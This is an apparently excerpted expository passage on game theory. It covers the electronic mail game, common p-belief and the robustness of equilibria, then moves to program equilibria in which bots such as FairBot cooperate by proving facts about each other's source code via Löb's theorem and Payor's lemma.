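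In De Jaegher's version of the game, the computers stop sending messages after a last stage. Bill and Rose can then coordinate, but only if each goes when every message he or she could have received has arrived. They meet less often when the system allows more messages.

| Messages allowed | Chance that both go when the good film is at the cinema (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
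| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 0% |

Rose slightly prefers two messages to one, because Bill's receipt ensures that she never goes alone. Bill prefers one, because with two he may go alone instead. Neither wants more than two. De Jaegher suggests that fear of endless confirmations may explain the contract law rule that a person who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as they post it, even if no acknowledgement comes.

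### Where the induction starts

The induction starts from the assumption that Rose stays home when the good film is on television. Without that assumption, there is another equilibrium, in which both players go to the cinema every night. They each get 0 when the good film is on television, but neither can gain by staying home alone. Each player averages 0.8 in this equilibrium, against 1.2 if both always stayed home, so Rubinstein's assumption is natural. Morris and Shin do not need it, because a general never gains by attacking a prepared enemy, whatever the other general does.

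Morris and Shin point out that the unravelling occurs however rarely the enemy is prepared, provided that the messengers are reliable enough. If the enemy is prepared one night in twenty and one messenger in a hundred disappears, a general who has heard nothing thinks it 84% likely that the enemy is prepared, so he stays in camp and the unravelling begins.

If one messenger in ten disappears, receiving no message is weaker evidence that the enemy is prepared, and the second general thinks this only 34% likely. If victory is worth 2 and a failed attack −3, he does better to attack even without a message, provided that the first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared. Unlike with the more reliable messengers, there is then an equilibrium in which both generals attack whenever the enemy is unprepared.

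Liang notes that whether the result is surprising depends on how one thinks of a high count. It seems paradoxical if, like Rubinstein, one considers a high count almost the same as common knowledge. Liang also offers another view. When messages can get lost, there are infinitely many possible pairs of counts, and whenever the good film is at the cinema, each player is unsure which of two counts the other has. If messages never got lost, the only possibilities would be no messages or an endless exchange, and both players would know which had happened. Even a very small ε therefore creates a different kind of situation from ε = 0. On this view, the number of levels of knowledge is a poor measure of closeness to common knowledge, and it would be better to ask how probable the players find each level, as the theory of common p-belief does.

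### Choosing whether to send messages

People do not usually confirm messages automatically. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players decide whether to communicate and made communication costly. The game then has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore messages and one in which a single message is enough. Chains of receipts also remain possible, though they are wasteful. De Jaegher explains that if Bill will go only after several receipts, Rose has to make sure he has received them all before she risks going, which in turn justifies his waiting.

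De Jaegher goes further by allowing false receipts. Bill might confirm a message he never received, just as people say "OK" to remarks they did not catch. If Rose and Bill rely on a long chain of receipts, they need to deter this. Rose can stay home when she detects a false receipt, but she also has to reply as though nothing were wrong, or Bill would guess what had happened and stay home too. Since sending a message lowers her payoff, she has no reason to send another once she has decided to stay home. The threat is therefore not credible, and the longest chains are no longer believable equilibria.

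A different argument removes the shorter chains. If Bill gets a receipt from Rose for a message he never sent, he should conclude that she hopes to meet him, and go. Messages cost something, and she would not have paid for one if she planned to stay home. But if a false receipt works as well as a true one, the chain serves no purpose. Of the equilibria with chains of receipts that De Jaegher examines, only those with a single invitation or an invitation and one confirmation remain.

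Morris (2002) writes more cautiously in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion "may be robust to strategic decisions about whether to communicate". These models suggest that voluntary messages make coordination possible but do not guarantee it.

### Late messages

Morris also finds that coordination fails when the timing of messages is more realistic. Morris and Shin give the generals the same uncertain delay that R2 and D2 faced. The first general sends only one message, which is sure to arrive, either at once or a second later with equal probability. The generals' clocks do not agree. Each general gains 2 per second while both attack, and a general who attacks alone loses 3 per second.

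Generals who followed orders would do well here. The first could attack on sending the message and the second on receiving it, so one of them would fight alone for at most a second. But suppose the generals choose for themselves, and the second plans to attack ten seconds after the message arrives. Ten seconds after sending it, the first general thinks there is an even chance that the second has begun attacking. Attacking during the next second would be worth −0.5 to him on average, so he waits until eleven seconds have passed.

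The second general now expects the first to attack eleven seconds after sending the message. Ten seconds after receiving it, he cannot tell whether ten or eleven seconds have passed since it was sent, so he also waits another second. The first general then has a reason to wait twelve seconds, and so on. No pair of waiting times is an equilibrium, and the generals never attack.

### Unequal losses and mediators

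The unravelling is sensitive to how messages get lost. In the original game, the network is equally likely to lose a message from either player. De Jaegher's *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game* (2015) reports Dimitri's 2004 result that coordination is possible when the two rates differ. Suppose the network loses one in a hundred of Bill's messages but only one in a thousand of Rose's. When Rose gets no receipt, there is only a 9% chance that her message got lost rather than Bill's receipt. If Bill goes whenever he hears from her, her expected payoff from going is about 1.5, so she goes and the unravelling stops.

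Coordination also depends on who sends the news. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Receipts can disrupt coordination here as well, but less easily. In an exercise by Liang, two spies each report to a home base when the coast is clear. Once the base has heard from both, it writes back to both, they confirm, and so on.

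A spy who hears nothing after his latest confirmation has four possible explanations, each about equally likely. The base's last message may not have reached the other spy, the other spy's confirmation may have been lost, his own may have been lost, or the base's reply to him may have been lost. The other spy is a step behind only in the first case, which has a probability of about one in four, compared with one in two for Rose. Coordination is therefore sure to fail only if L is more than three times M. With L = 2 and M = 1, the spies can sometimes act together.

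### More than two players

Rubinstein's result survives in some larger groups. In Morris's version, a random sample of players learns the news, another random sample learns what the first sample learned, and so on. Under conditions that Morris sets out, the players never act if this continues for ever. De Jaegher explains that in such arrangements the news can travel by only one route.

In other arrangements, the news can travel by several routes. De Jaegher (2007), in *Communication Networks in the N-Player Electronic Mail Game*, considers a network in which everyone forwards every message to everyone else up to a last stage. Suppose Tom joins Bill and Rose, and all three must go to the cinema for anyone to enjoy it. Rose writes to Bill and Tom, each of them forwards her message to the other two, and the exchange ends there. If each person goes only after receiving every message they could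 receive, all six messages must arrive, which happens 94% of the time with ε = 0.01.

There is also an equilibrium in which each player goes after receiving any one message, if L is large enough for Rose to stay home when she gets no reply. All three then go more than 99.9% of the time, because Tom can hear the news from Bill if Rose's message to him gets lost. De Jaegher's 2015 paper shows that adding rounds can make success more likely, since the number of routes grows with each round, whereas with two players every extra message makes success less likely. But the earlier paper finds that if the forwarding never stops and the players act only on particular chains of who knows what, they still never act together.

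### Is it only about receipts?

Morris and Shin accept that the failure can look like an artefact of a badly designed system, since nobody would choose to communicate the way Rubinstein's computers do. They reply that people often cannot choose how they learn about their situation. They cite Carlsson and van Damme (1993), whose players send each other no messages and each observe the payoffs with a small private error. If Bill's reading suggests that the risky action is just worth taking, Rose's may be slightly lower, and she has to consider that his may be lower than hers. Morris and Shin report that this has the same consequences as the exchange of receipts.

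## How much shared belief is enough when common knowledge is missing?

Liang distinguishes two ways of coming close to common knowledge. With "almost-common" knowledge, people are certain at many levels but not all of them, like a player with a count of 50 in the electronic mail game. With common "almost-knowledge", people hold beliefs at every level, but with a probability slightly below 1. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed the theory of common almost-knowledge in the same year that Rubinstein published his game.

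### Almost public events

A person p-believes something if she gives it a probability of at least p. Something is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Monderer and Samet gave an equivalent test that avoids checking these infinitely many levels. They call an event p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, describe such events as "almost public". A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

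Suppose that a 0.9-evident event has happened, and that whenever it happens, everyone 0.9-believes that the good film is at the cinema. Everyone gives the event a probability of at least 0.9, so everyone 0.9-believes that everyone 0.9-believes the news about the film. The same step applies to this new fact, and to the next, without end. With a probability of 1 instead of 0.9, this is essentially the reasoning by which a public announcement produces common knowledge.

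### One message against endless receipts

Suppose two networks each lose one message in a hundred. On the first, Rose's computer sends Bill a single message when the good film is at the cinema, and his computer sends nothing back. On the second, their computers exchange automatic receipts, as in Rubinstein's game.

On the network without receipts, whenever Rose's message is sent and arrives, Bill is certain that this has happened and Rose gives it 99% probability, so the event is 0.99-evident. Both players also know then that the good film is at the cinema. That fact and the message's arrival are therefore common 0.99-belief as soon as the message arrives.

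With receipts, the best candidate for a p-evident event is that both counts have reached some minimum, say 10. But suppose Rose's count is exactly 10. Then, as in the unravelling, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bill's count is only 9. The probability she gives to the event is

(1 − ε) / (2 − ε) = 0.99 / 1.99 ≈ 0.4975.

The same happens with any other minimum, so the film's location is never common p-belief when p is at least one half, as Morris and Shin show. The first delivery makes it common 0.4975-belief, and later receipts cannot raise that figure.

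| ε = 0.01, good film at the cinema | One message, no receipts | Automatic receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mutual knowledge about the film | at most 1 | 99 on average |
| Highest p for which its location can be common p-belief | 0.99 | 0.4975 |
| The same p as losses become ever rarer | approaches 1 | approaches 0.5 |
| Can both go, if M = 2 and L = 3? | yes | no |

Adding receipts to the network gives the players about a hundred times as many levels of knowledge but about half as much common belief. Making the network more reliable does not help, because the highest p for which they have common p-belief jumps from one half to 1 only when ε, the chance that a message is lost, is exactly 0.

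In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) calls a fact weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given people's information, or would be if they threw some of that information away. The film's location can be weak common 0.99-belief even with receipts, because throwing the receipts away would leave people with the same information as in the network without them. Morris shows that this weaker condition is enough for approximate versions of Aumann's agreement theorem, but the electronic mail game shows that it is not enough for coordination.

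### Why more levels do not add up to common belief

Suppose p = 0.6. Once Bill's count is at least 1, both players 0.6-believe that the film is at the cinema. Once Rose's count is at least 2, both 0.6-believe that they both 0.6-believe this, because until then she thinks it less than 50% likely that Bill has heard from her. The third level requires Bill's count to be at least 2, and the fourth requires Rose's to be at least 3. Each level requires one more delivery, and the exchange always stops, so some level always fails.

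Morris found that the failure can be harder to see than this. One can follow single chains of belief (Rose believes that Bill believes that Rose believes, and so on) instead of asking at each level what both believe. The two methods give the same result if people are certain, but can give different results if they are only confident. His example has six equally likely cases, so it can be explained with a die.

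A referee rolls a fair die and gets a 3. Rose learns the exact number if it is 3 or 4, and otherwise learns only whether it is in {1, 2} or {5, 6}. Bill learns only whether the number is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. Let p be 0.6, and take the fact that the number is at most 3. Rose is certain of this fact and Bill gives it probability 2/3, so both believe it with probability at least p. Longer chains, in which Rose believes with probability at least p that Bill believes the fact with probability at least p, and so on, also hold at every length, whether they start with Rose or Bill.

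Yet the fact is not common 0.6-belief. Bill is two-thirds sure that Rose believes the fact, which is true if the number is 1 or 3, and two-thirds sure that she believes that he believes it, which is true if the number is 3 or 4. But he is only one-third sure of both, because both are true only if the number is 3. Unlike certainty, strong belief in each of two claims does not guarantee strong belief in both together. Morris proved that for any p below 1 and any r above one half, there are situations in which every chain holds with probability p on almost all occasions, yet the fact is never common r-belief.

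### From shared belief to behaviour

Monderer and Samet's theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by switching to another action. If a game with finitely many actions has a strict equilibrium when its payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 the players can still follow that equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for p close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players nearly always act as they would with common knowledge.

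*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof, which works as follows for Bill and Rose. With M = 2 and L = 3, a player who knows that the good film is at the cinema does best to go if the other is at least L/(L + M) = 60% likely to go. The proof adds a rule that forces both to go whenever the film's location is common 0.6-belief and leaves them free to choose otherwise. This restricted game has an equilibrium. Whenever the rule applies, each player thinks it at least 60% likely that the rule applies to the other, who will then be at the cinema. Each would therefore go without being forced, so the equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the real game.

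In some games, the theorem does not require p to be near 1. Here any p of at least 0.6 is enough, so the single message, which gives 0.99, is sufficient, but the receipts, which give 0.4975, are not. When M = 3 and L = 2, the threshold drops to 0.4, and receipts provide enough common belief to make coordination possible, as in the earlier calculation.

The restriction to finitely many actions matters. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals meeting every weekend in peacetime on one general's Main Street, which has an open-air bar at one end (point 0) and a restaurant at the other (point 1). Both generals prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, but each mainly wants to stand where the other is. The local general sees the weather, while the visitor relies on a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time, so the weather is common 0.99-belief.

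Each general does best by standing at the average of the other's two possible positions, weighted by their probabilities. On a dry day, the local general stands 1% of the way from the visitor's dry-day position to the visitor's wet-day position. The distance between one general's two positions is therefore 98% of the distance between the other's. Since this holds in both directions, each distance must equal 0.98 × 0.98 times itself, so both are zero. The generals meet at the same spot whatever the weather, and any error rate above 0 leads to the same result. With a continuous range of actions, they could use the forecast only if they had common knowledge. A Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions, so this difficulty does not arise there.

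### How payoffs set the threshold

The figure of 60% for Bill and Rose is an instance of a general measure, p-dominance, introduced by Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. A pair of actions is p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever the other is at least p likely to do their part. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, and an equilibrium is more secure the lower its p. When the good film is at the cinema, going is 0.6-dominant and staying home is 0.4-dominant. (A source-reading program that weighs cooperation against a sure payoff faces a threshold of the same sort.)

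In a symmetric game with two actions and two such equilibria, the two thresholds add up to 1, so one of them is below one half unless they tie. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium with the lower threshold risk-dominant. A player would choose it if the other were equally likely to take either action. For Bill and Rose, the risk-dominant equilibrium is staying home. When the players' payoffs differ, the two players' thresholds for the risk-dominant equilibrium add up to less than 1.

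Shin and colleagues also define the belief potential of an information system, and prove that an equilibrium is the only one left if it is p-dominant for some p below that potential. In the electronic mail game, staying home is the only equilibrium left because its threshold of 40% is below 50.25%, the lowest probability that either player ever assigns to the other being one step behind.

Shared losses also change the threshold. If both players lose 3 whenever only one goes, going is best when the other is at least 37.5% likely to go, which makes going risk-dominant. Morris and Shin's finding that players with shared losses can coordinate under any system of messages requires this threshold to be below one half.

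### Which equilibria survive every small doubt

Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked what happens when all we know about the players' doubts is that they are rarely justified. They call an equilibrium of a game robust if every game in which, almost always, the payoffs are the same and each player knows their own has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything, and the players may learn about the payoffs through any system, including Rubinstein's.

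Their main tool is a link between how likely an event is and how often it is common p-belief. Suppose the good film is at the cinema on 99% of nights, and take p = 0.375, the threshold with shared losses. The other 1% of nights can cause doubt on nights when the film is there, because a player may be unable to tell them apart. But a player gives the film's being there less than 0.375 only if bad nights make up more than 0.625 of those he cannot distinguish. So the bad nights can spoil good nights worth at most 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 of their own probability. These newly spoiled nights can make the other player doubt further nights worth at most 0.6 of theirs, and so on:

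1% × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 2.5%.

On at least 97.5% of nights, the film's location is therefore common 0.375-belief, whatever the messages. The only further assumption is that the players start from the same probabilities. In general, when p is below one half, an event that fails with probability δ is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). When p reaches one half, each round of doubt can be as large as the last, so the sum has no limit. Kajii and Morris show that an event can then be almost certain and still never be common p-belief.

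A risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore robust. Leaving aside ties, every two-player game with two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, the risk-dominant one is robust. With more players or actions, an equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds add up to less than 1, a condition that becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows.

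Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players stand in a circle and each picks heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. A player who picks heads or tails wins 1 by differing from a particular neighbour, loses 1 by matching, and gets 0 if that neighbour plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and any player who deviated from it alone would do worse. Even so, if there is a tiny chance that one player is bound to pick a particular side, the players' beliefs about one another can lead all of them to abandon the safe option.

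For such a chain to form, one player's situation must be evidence about another's. Kajii and Morris report in a later survey that every strict equilibrium survives small, independent doubts. If each player independently has a 1% chance of having unusual payoffs, Rose stays 99% sure that Bill is ordinary whatever she learns about herself, so "both are ordinary" is a 0.99-evident event. A missing receipt is harmful because Rose does learn something about Bill from it.

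### Doubts that can select any action

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz argue that whether to predict the risk-dominant equilibrium when common knowledge is in doubt depends on which doubts one allows. They build two versions of the electronic mail game. In both, the payoffs on an ordinary night are one fifth of those Bill and Rose face when the good film is at the cinema. Half of all nights are ordinary, and Rose's computer sends its message only on those nights. The network loses half of all messages.

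In one version, the film on the other nights is so bad that going is worth −2 in company and −7 alone. Rose stays home on those nights, and by the usual induction both players stay home on every ordinary night. In the other version, the film on the other nights is so good that going is worth 6 in company and 1 alone, so Rose goes whatever Bill does. If Bill hears nothing, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is one of these nights, so he goes too. If Rose sends a message and gets no receipt, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Bill heard nothing and is going. Her expected payoff from going is at least 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so she goes. By induction, both players now go to the cinema every night instead.

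In both versions, a player with a count of 50 knows that the night is ordinary, that the other player knows this, and so on through the same long series of levels. The versions differ only beyond those levels, yet both players stay home in one version and go in the other.

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this to any rationalizable action, meaning one that survives when we repeatedly remove the actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining actions. For any player with finitely many possible situations to consider, any of her rationalizable actions, and any number of levels of belief, there is another player whose beliefs match hers almost exactly up to that level and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The construction starts with a player for whom the action is best whatever happens. In the film example, Rose will go if she is sure that Bill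 believes the film is the wonderful one, Bill will go if he is sure that Rose is sure of this, and so on. The false belief can be fifty levels up, with every belief below it correct.

This limits what anyone can conclude from a single model of doubt. Game theorists often choose among several equilibria with a refinement, a rule such as "choose the risk-dominant equilibrium" or "choose the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for everyone". Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's prediction holds for all nearby beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable action. In their example, both actions are rationalizable for Bill and Rose, so neither "they will meet" nor "they will stay home" holds for all nearby beliefs. Where only one action is rationalizable, small changes to distant levels of belief do not affect the prediction.

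Kajii and Morris reach a different conclusion because they count a game as close only if the ordinary payoffs hold almost all the time, and in both of Weinstein and Yildiz's versions those payoffs hold only half the time. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that in many real situations no commonly known process produces the players' beliefs, so there is no agreed figure for how often the payoffs are ordinary. An observer can find out at most a few levels of what the players believe. Kajii and Morris's measure seems better if Bill and Rose use a network whose loss rate both know. But if they are strangers who have only their present opinions about each other, it is hard to say what the measure would refer to.

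Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, questions the result on other grounds. Weinstein and Yildiz assume that, for every action, common knowledge leaves open some payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others do, which is why the example needs the wonderful film. Penta considers this assumption too demanding for many settings, where players can reasonably take some facts about the payoffs for granted. But limiting doubts about payoffs does not always restore sharp predictions. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz study repeated games and find that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone can be the only rationalizable ones for some nearby beliefs. This holds even if the repeated structure of the payoffs and the players' discount rate are common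 knowledge.

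## What must two programs know to cooperate by reading each other's code?

The filmgoers and the generals act after seeing their messages, so what each knows about the other matters when they act. Bill and Rose, by contrast, decide when they submit their programs. A computer then runs the programs, and each program's action follows from its own code and the file it receives. Getting two programs to cooperate when they run requires much less knowledge than choosing them wisely.

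### Two facts

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the outcome of a game between two programs with a short function that runs each program on the other's source code and returns the two actions. If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, the result depends on whether each program received the other's true code. If both did, both programs cooperate.

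Nobody has to know either fact. Suppose the network delivers both files, but Bill is convinced that it lost his and Rose is convinced that it lost hers. The programs still cooperate, because their owners' beliefs are not among their inputs. Receipts make no difference either, because no instruction in CliqueBot depends on whether its own code arrived. Its action doesn't depend on a count of messages, so doubt about the next message can't change it. Order 0 of knowledge is enough, because the facts only have to be true.

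CliqueBot seems to need little knowledge because it only compares the two programs' texts. FairBot's action depends on what the other program will do, which may in turn depend on what FairBot will do. This seems to bring back the hierarchy of what each program knows about the other's knowledge.

### How two FairBots reach a proof

Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Bill's program therefore seems to need a proof that Rose's can prove that Bill's can prove, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do if their proofs were limited in length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

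They were wrong, as Barasz and colleagues show with a proof they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Both programs look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express claims about what computer programs do. Let A be the statement that Bill's FairBot cooperates with Rose's, and B the statement that Rose's cooperates with Bill's.

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because Rose's FairBot looks for exactly such a proof and cooperates when it finds one. In the same way, if B is provable, then A is true. Both claims follow directly from the code.
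2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the single statement "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable, since a proof of the whole yields a proof of each part.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The last line is the key step, and it relies on Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X, though one might expect a trustworthy set of axioms to prove such a statement for every X, including false ones. Critch and colleagues note that Gödel's incompleteness theorems are the special case where X is a contradiction.

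Their outline of why the theorem holds also shows how the regress ends. Logic lets us construct a sentence that refers to itself, in this case "If this sentence is provable, both FairBots cooperate."

- Suppose there were a proof of this sentence. By checking that proof, we could also prove that the sentence is provable. Putting the two together would give us a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
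- If there is a proof that both cooperate, they do cooperate, as line 4 established.
- So if the sentence is provable, both FairBots cooperate. That is the sentence itself, and we have just proved it.
- Since we have a proof of the sentence, it is provable, and so both FairBots cooperate.

The programs need only one finite proof in place of the endless series. The series still exists, because once it is provable that both programs cooperate, it is also provable that this is provable, and so on without end. But these levels follow from the proof, so neither program has to work through them before it acts. A public announcement produces levels of knowledge in a similar way.

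Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection between two copies of FairBot looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The copies cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but none to defect. Critch and colleagues reverse this rule in CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If the limit on proof length is large enough, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped, even though CUPOD sounds more trusting than FairBot.

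### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search has no limit, so no real computer can run it. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and this version covers DupocBot.

Suppose DupocBot reads only proofs of at most k characters. With k = 10, it would defect even against a program that always cooperates, since a proof that the program cooperates does not fit into ten characters. Two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. A proof of their cooperation has to mention k, but even a trillion takes only 13 digits to write. The rest of the proof has a fixed length, so the proof grows far more slowly than k and eventually fits.

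The argument requires a proof system that can describe any computer program, write large numbers compactly and introduce abbreviations. The system must also be able to check a proof of k characters with a second proof that is at most a fixed multiple of k in length, because the argument turns a proof into a proof that the first one exists. Critch and colleagues consider these properties typical of real proof systems.

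Speed is a more serious obstacle. The simplest DupocBot tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the theorem. If both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Their paper listed ten open problems, including whether existing proof software could find the proof on an ordinary computer.

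### What the programs must share

According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate without using the same axioms. They cooperate if some common core of axioms supports the Löb argument, both programs' systems can prove everything the core can prove, and the core can prove this about them. For example, a FairBot that uses Peano Arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

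The two programs do not have to follow the same rule either. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". Two such programs cooperate, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other, and each also cooperates with DupocBot. Oesterheld extended this to four designs: DupocBot, CIMCIC, a more demanding relative of FairBot called PrudentBot, and a program that usually runs the other program and copies its action. With suitable settings, any two of the four cooperate, but none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

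The other program also has to be readable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. DupocBot would defect against such a network even if the network were certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, since programs whose cooperation is easy to verify do better in a population that contains DupocBots.

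### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter proof of the same kind of cooperation. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses it for groups of three programs, whose proof systems may differ as long as each extends Peano Arithmetic. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the proof by calling a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. Each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy.

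A group is trustworthy if its members cooperate whenever they have a proof that the group cooperates. A group that cooperates is trivially trustworthy, so a proof that it cooperates yields a proof that it is trustworthy. Since the members cooperate when they have a proof of trustworthiness, they also cooperate when they have a proof of cooperation. This proves that the group is trustworthy. The members can find the same proof, so they cooperate.

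This argument takes about six lines of logic, while one that first proves Löb's theorem takes about eighteen. It needs no self-referential sentence and no step inside the system from "provable" to "provably provable". However, the members must be built to check trustworthiness, which FairBot does not do.

Payor's lemma may matter more for programs that can't prove anything about each other and can only be confident. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* says that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "very probable", and looks for a consistent logic of probability in which Payor's lemma still holds. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* gives a proof of such a version, but its author had not confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a hope. The established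 results so far cover programs that require proof.

### Being wrong without losing

Coordination fails in the electronic mail game because a player who goes to the cinema might be there alone. FairBot removes the corresponding risk of cooperating alone, provided that both programs read the true code and that its axioms prove only true statements. Even if the two programs are incompatible, FairBot's player gets at least P, the payoff for mutual defection, and never S, the lower payoff for cooperating with a defector.

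The table shows Bill's payoff for several programs that Rose might submit.

| Rose submits | Bill submits FairBot | Bill submits a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| A program too tangled to analyse | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |

Nothing in the table is negative. Bill need not be 60% sure, or even 1% sure, that Rose has submitted FairBot. He gains 2 by submitting it if she has, and gives up 1 if she has submitted a program that always cooperates. Leaving aside programs too complicated to analyse, FairBot is the better choice unless he thinks Rose is more than twice as likely to have submitted a program that always cooperates as to have submitted FairBot.

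PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues also designed, avoids even this sacrifice. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and, using slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, but cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

FairBot can be exploited if it reasons from a false axiom. Suppose Bill's FairBot uses the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and the rules count a program that never stops as a defector. Rose can submit a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and cooperates only if it finds one. Bill's FairBot deduces from its false axiom that she will cooperate, so it cooperates. Her search never ends, so she counts as a defector and he gets −1. This cannot happen if FairBot's axioms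 are true.

The strongest argument that cooperation does not need common knowledge is that FairBot never cooperates alone when both programs read the true code. Unravelling requires a player at the lowest level of knowledge who holds back, and a player one level up who holds back for fear of cooperating alone. FairBot does not face that risk, so two FairBots cooperate whenever each reads the other's true code, regardless of what anyone knows about those readings.

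### What the proof leaves out

The safety guarantee depends on both programs reading the true code. FairBot proves what Rose's program does when it runs on Bill's code. This is a fact of arithmetic, and it is true whether or not Rose's program actually received Bill's code. Bill's program therefore cannot learn from Rose's file whether his own file reached hers.

Suppose Rose's code reaches Bill but his code never reaches her. Bill's FairBot finds a valid proof that Rose's program cooperates when it receives his code, so it cooperates. Rose's FairBot has no code to reason about, finds no proof and defects. Bill gets S, just as he would with CliqueBot. Receipts cannot rule out this outcome.

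This does not contradict the theorem, because Barasz and colleagues' definition of an unexploitable program assumes that both programs have the right input. In Oesterheld's definition of the game, the payoffs also come from running each program on the other's code, so a file cannot be lost. Barasz and colleagues list the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" first among the artificial features of their set-up.

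The guarantee holds in practice only if one program can never read without the other also reading. The referee ensures this by cancelling the game unless she has both files. But then the two readings always occur together, which by Gonczarowski and Moses's theorem already amounts to common knowledge in their revised sense. So FairBots can cooperate without common knowledge, but a complete guarantee against S seems to require something very close to it. How much a program can lose under an incomplete guarantee depends on the payoffs and on how often files get lost.

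### Code that nobody submitted

Two FairBots cooperate if each reads the file that the other player actually submitted. For this to be an equilibrium, each FairBot must also be able to read any program that the other player might have submitted instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) accordingly divides the equilibrium proof into two parts: that the FairBots cooperate when they meet, and that neither player can gain by replacing one of them. The second part depends on what would happen if a player submitted a replacement, even though nobody does.

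Suppose each program fetches the other's code from a public registry, which still holds last week's version of Bill's program. Bill submits the same FairBot as last week, so each program receives the other's true code and both cooperate. But if Bill had submitted a program that always defects, Rose's program would have received the old FairBot, proved that it cooperates, and cooperated. Bill would have got a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If he knows how the registry works, he has an incentive to submit the defecting program.

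Every file in the original game's log is correct, so the fault would not appear there. The fault is in what the registry would have delivered if Bill had switched programs. The registry can deter Bill without catching every change. If it catches a change of program with probability v and otherwise delivers the old version, switching gives him 3 with probability 1 − v and 0 with probability v, so he has no reason to switch as long as v is at least one third. In general, v must be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

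Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, builds a similar requirement into a theory of games without programs. His players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, including those in which they choose differently. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching assumes the other's choice would stay the same. Fourny calls his assumption strong but suggests that it may be simpler than the usual ones, because players don't have to keep track of who knows what about whom.

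Much the same is true of visible code. If Bill is sure that Rose's program would read whatever he submitted, he can see, without considering what Rose knows about his knowledge, that switching would not benefit him. But this belief covers every program he could write, so it is much stronger than the belief that his file arrived.

### Writing the risk into the proof

FairBot's proof ignores the network, so Bill might try to improve FairBot. The improved program would have to prove that Rose's program will cooperate in the actual game, where the network sometimes loses his file.

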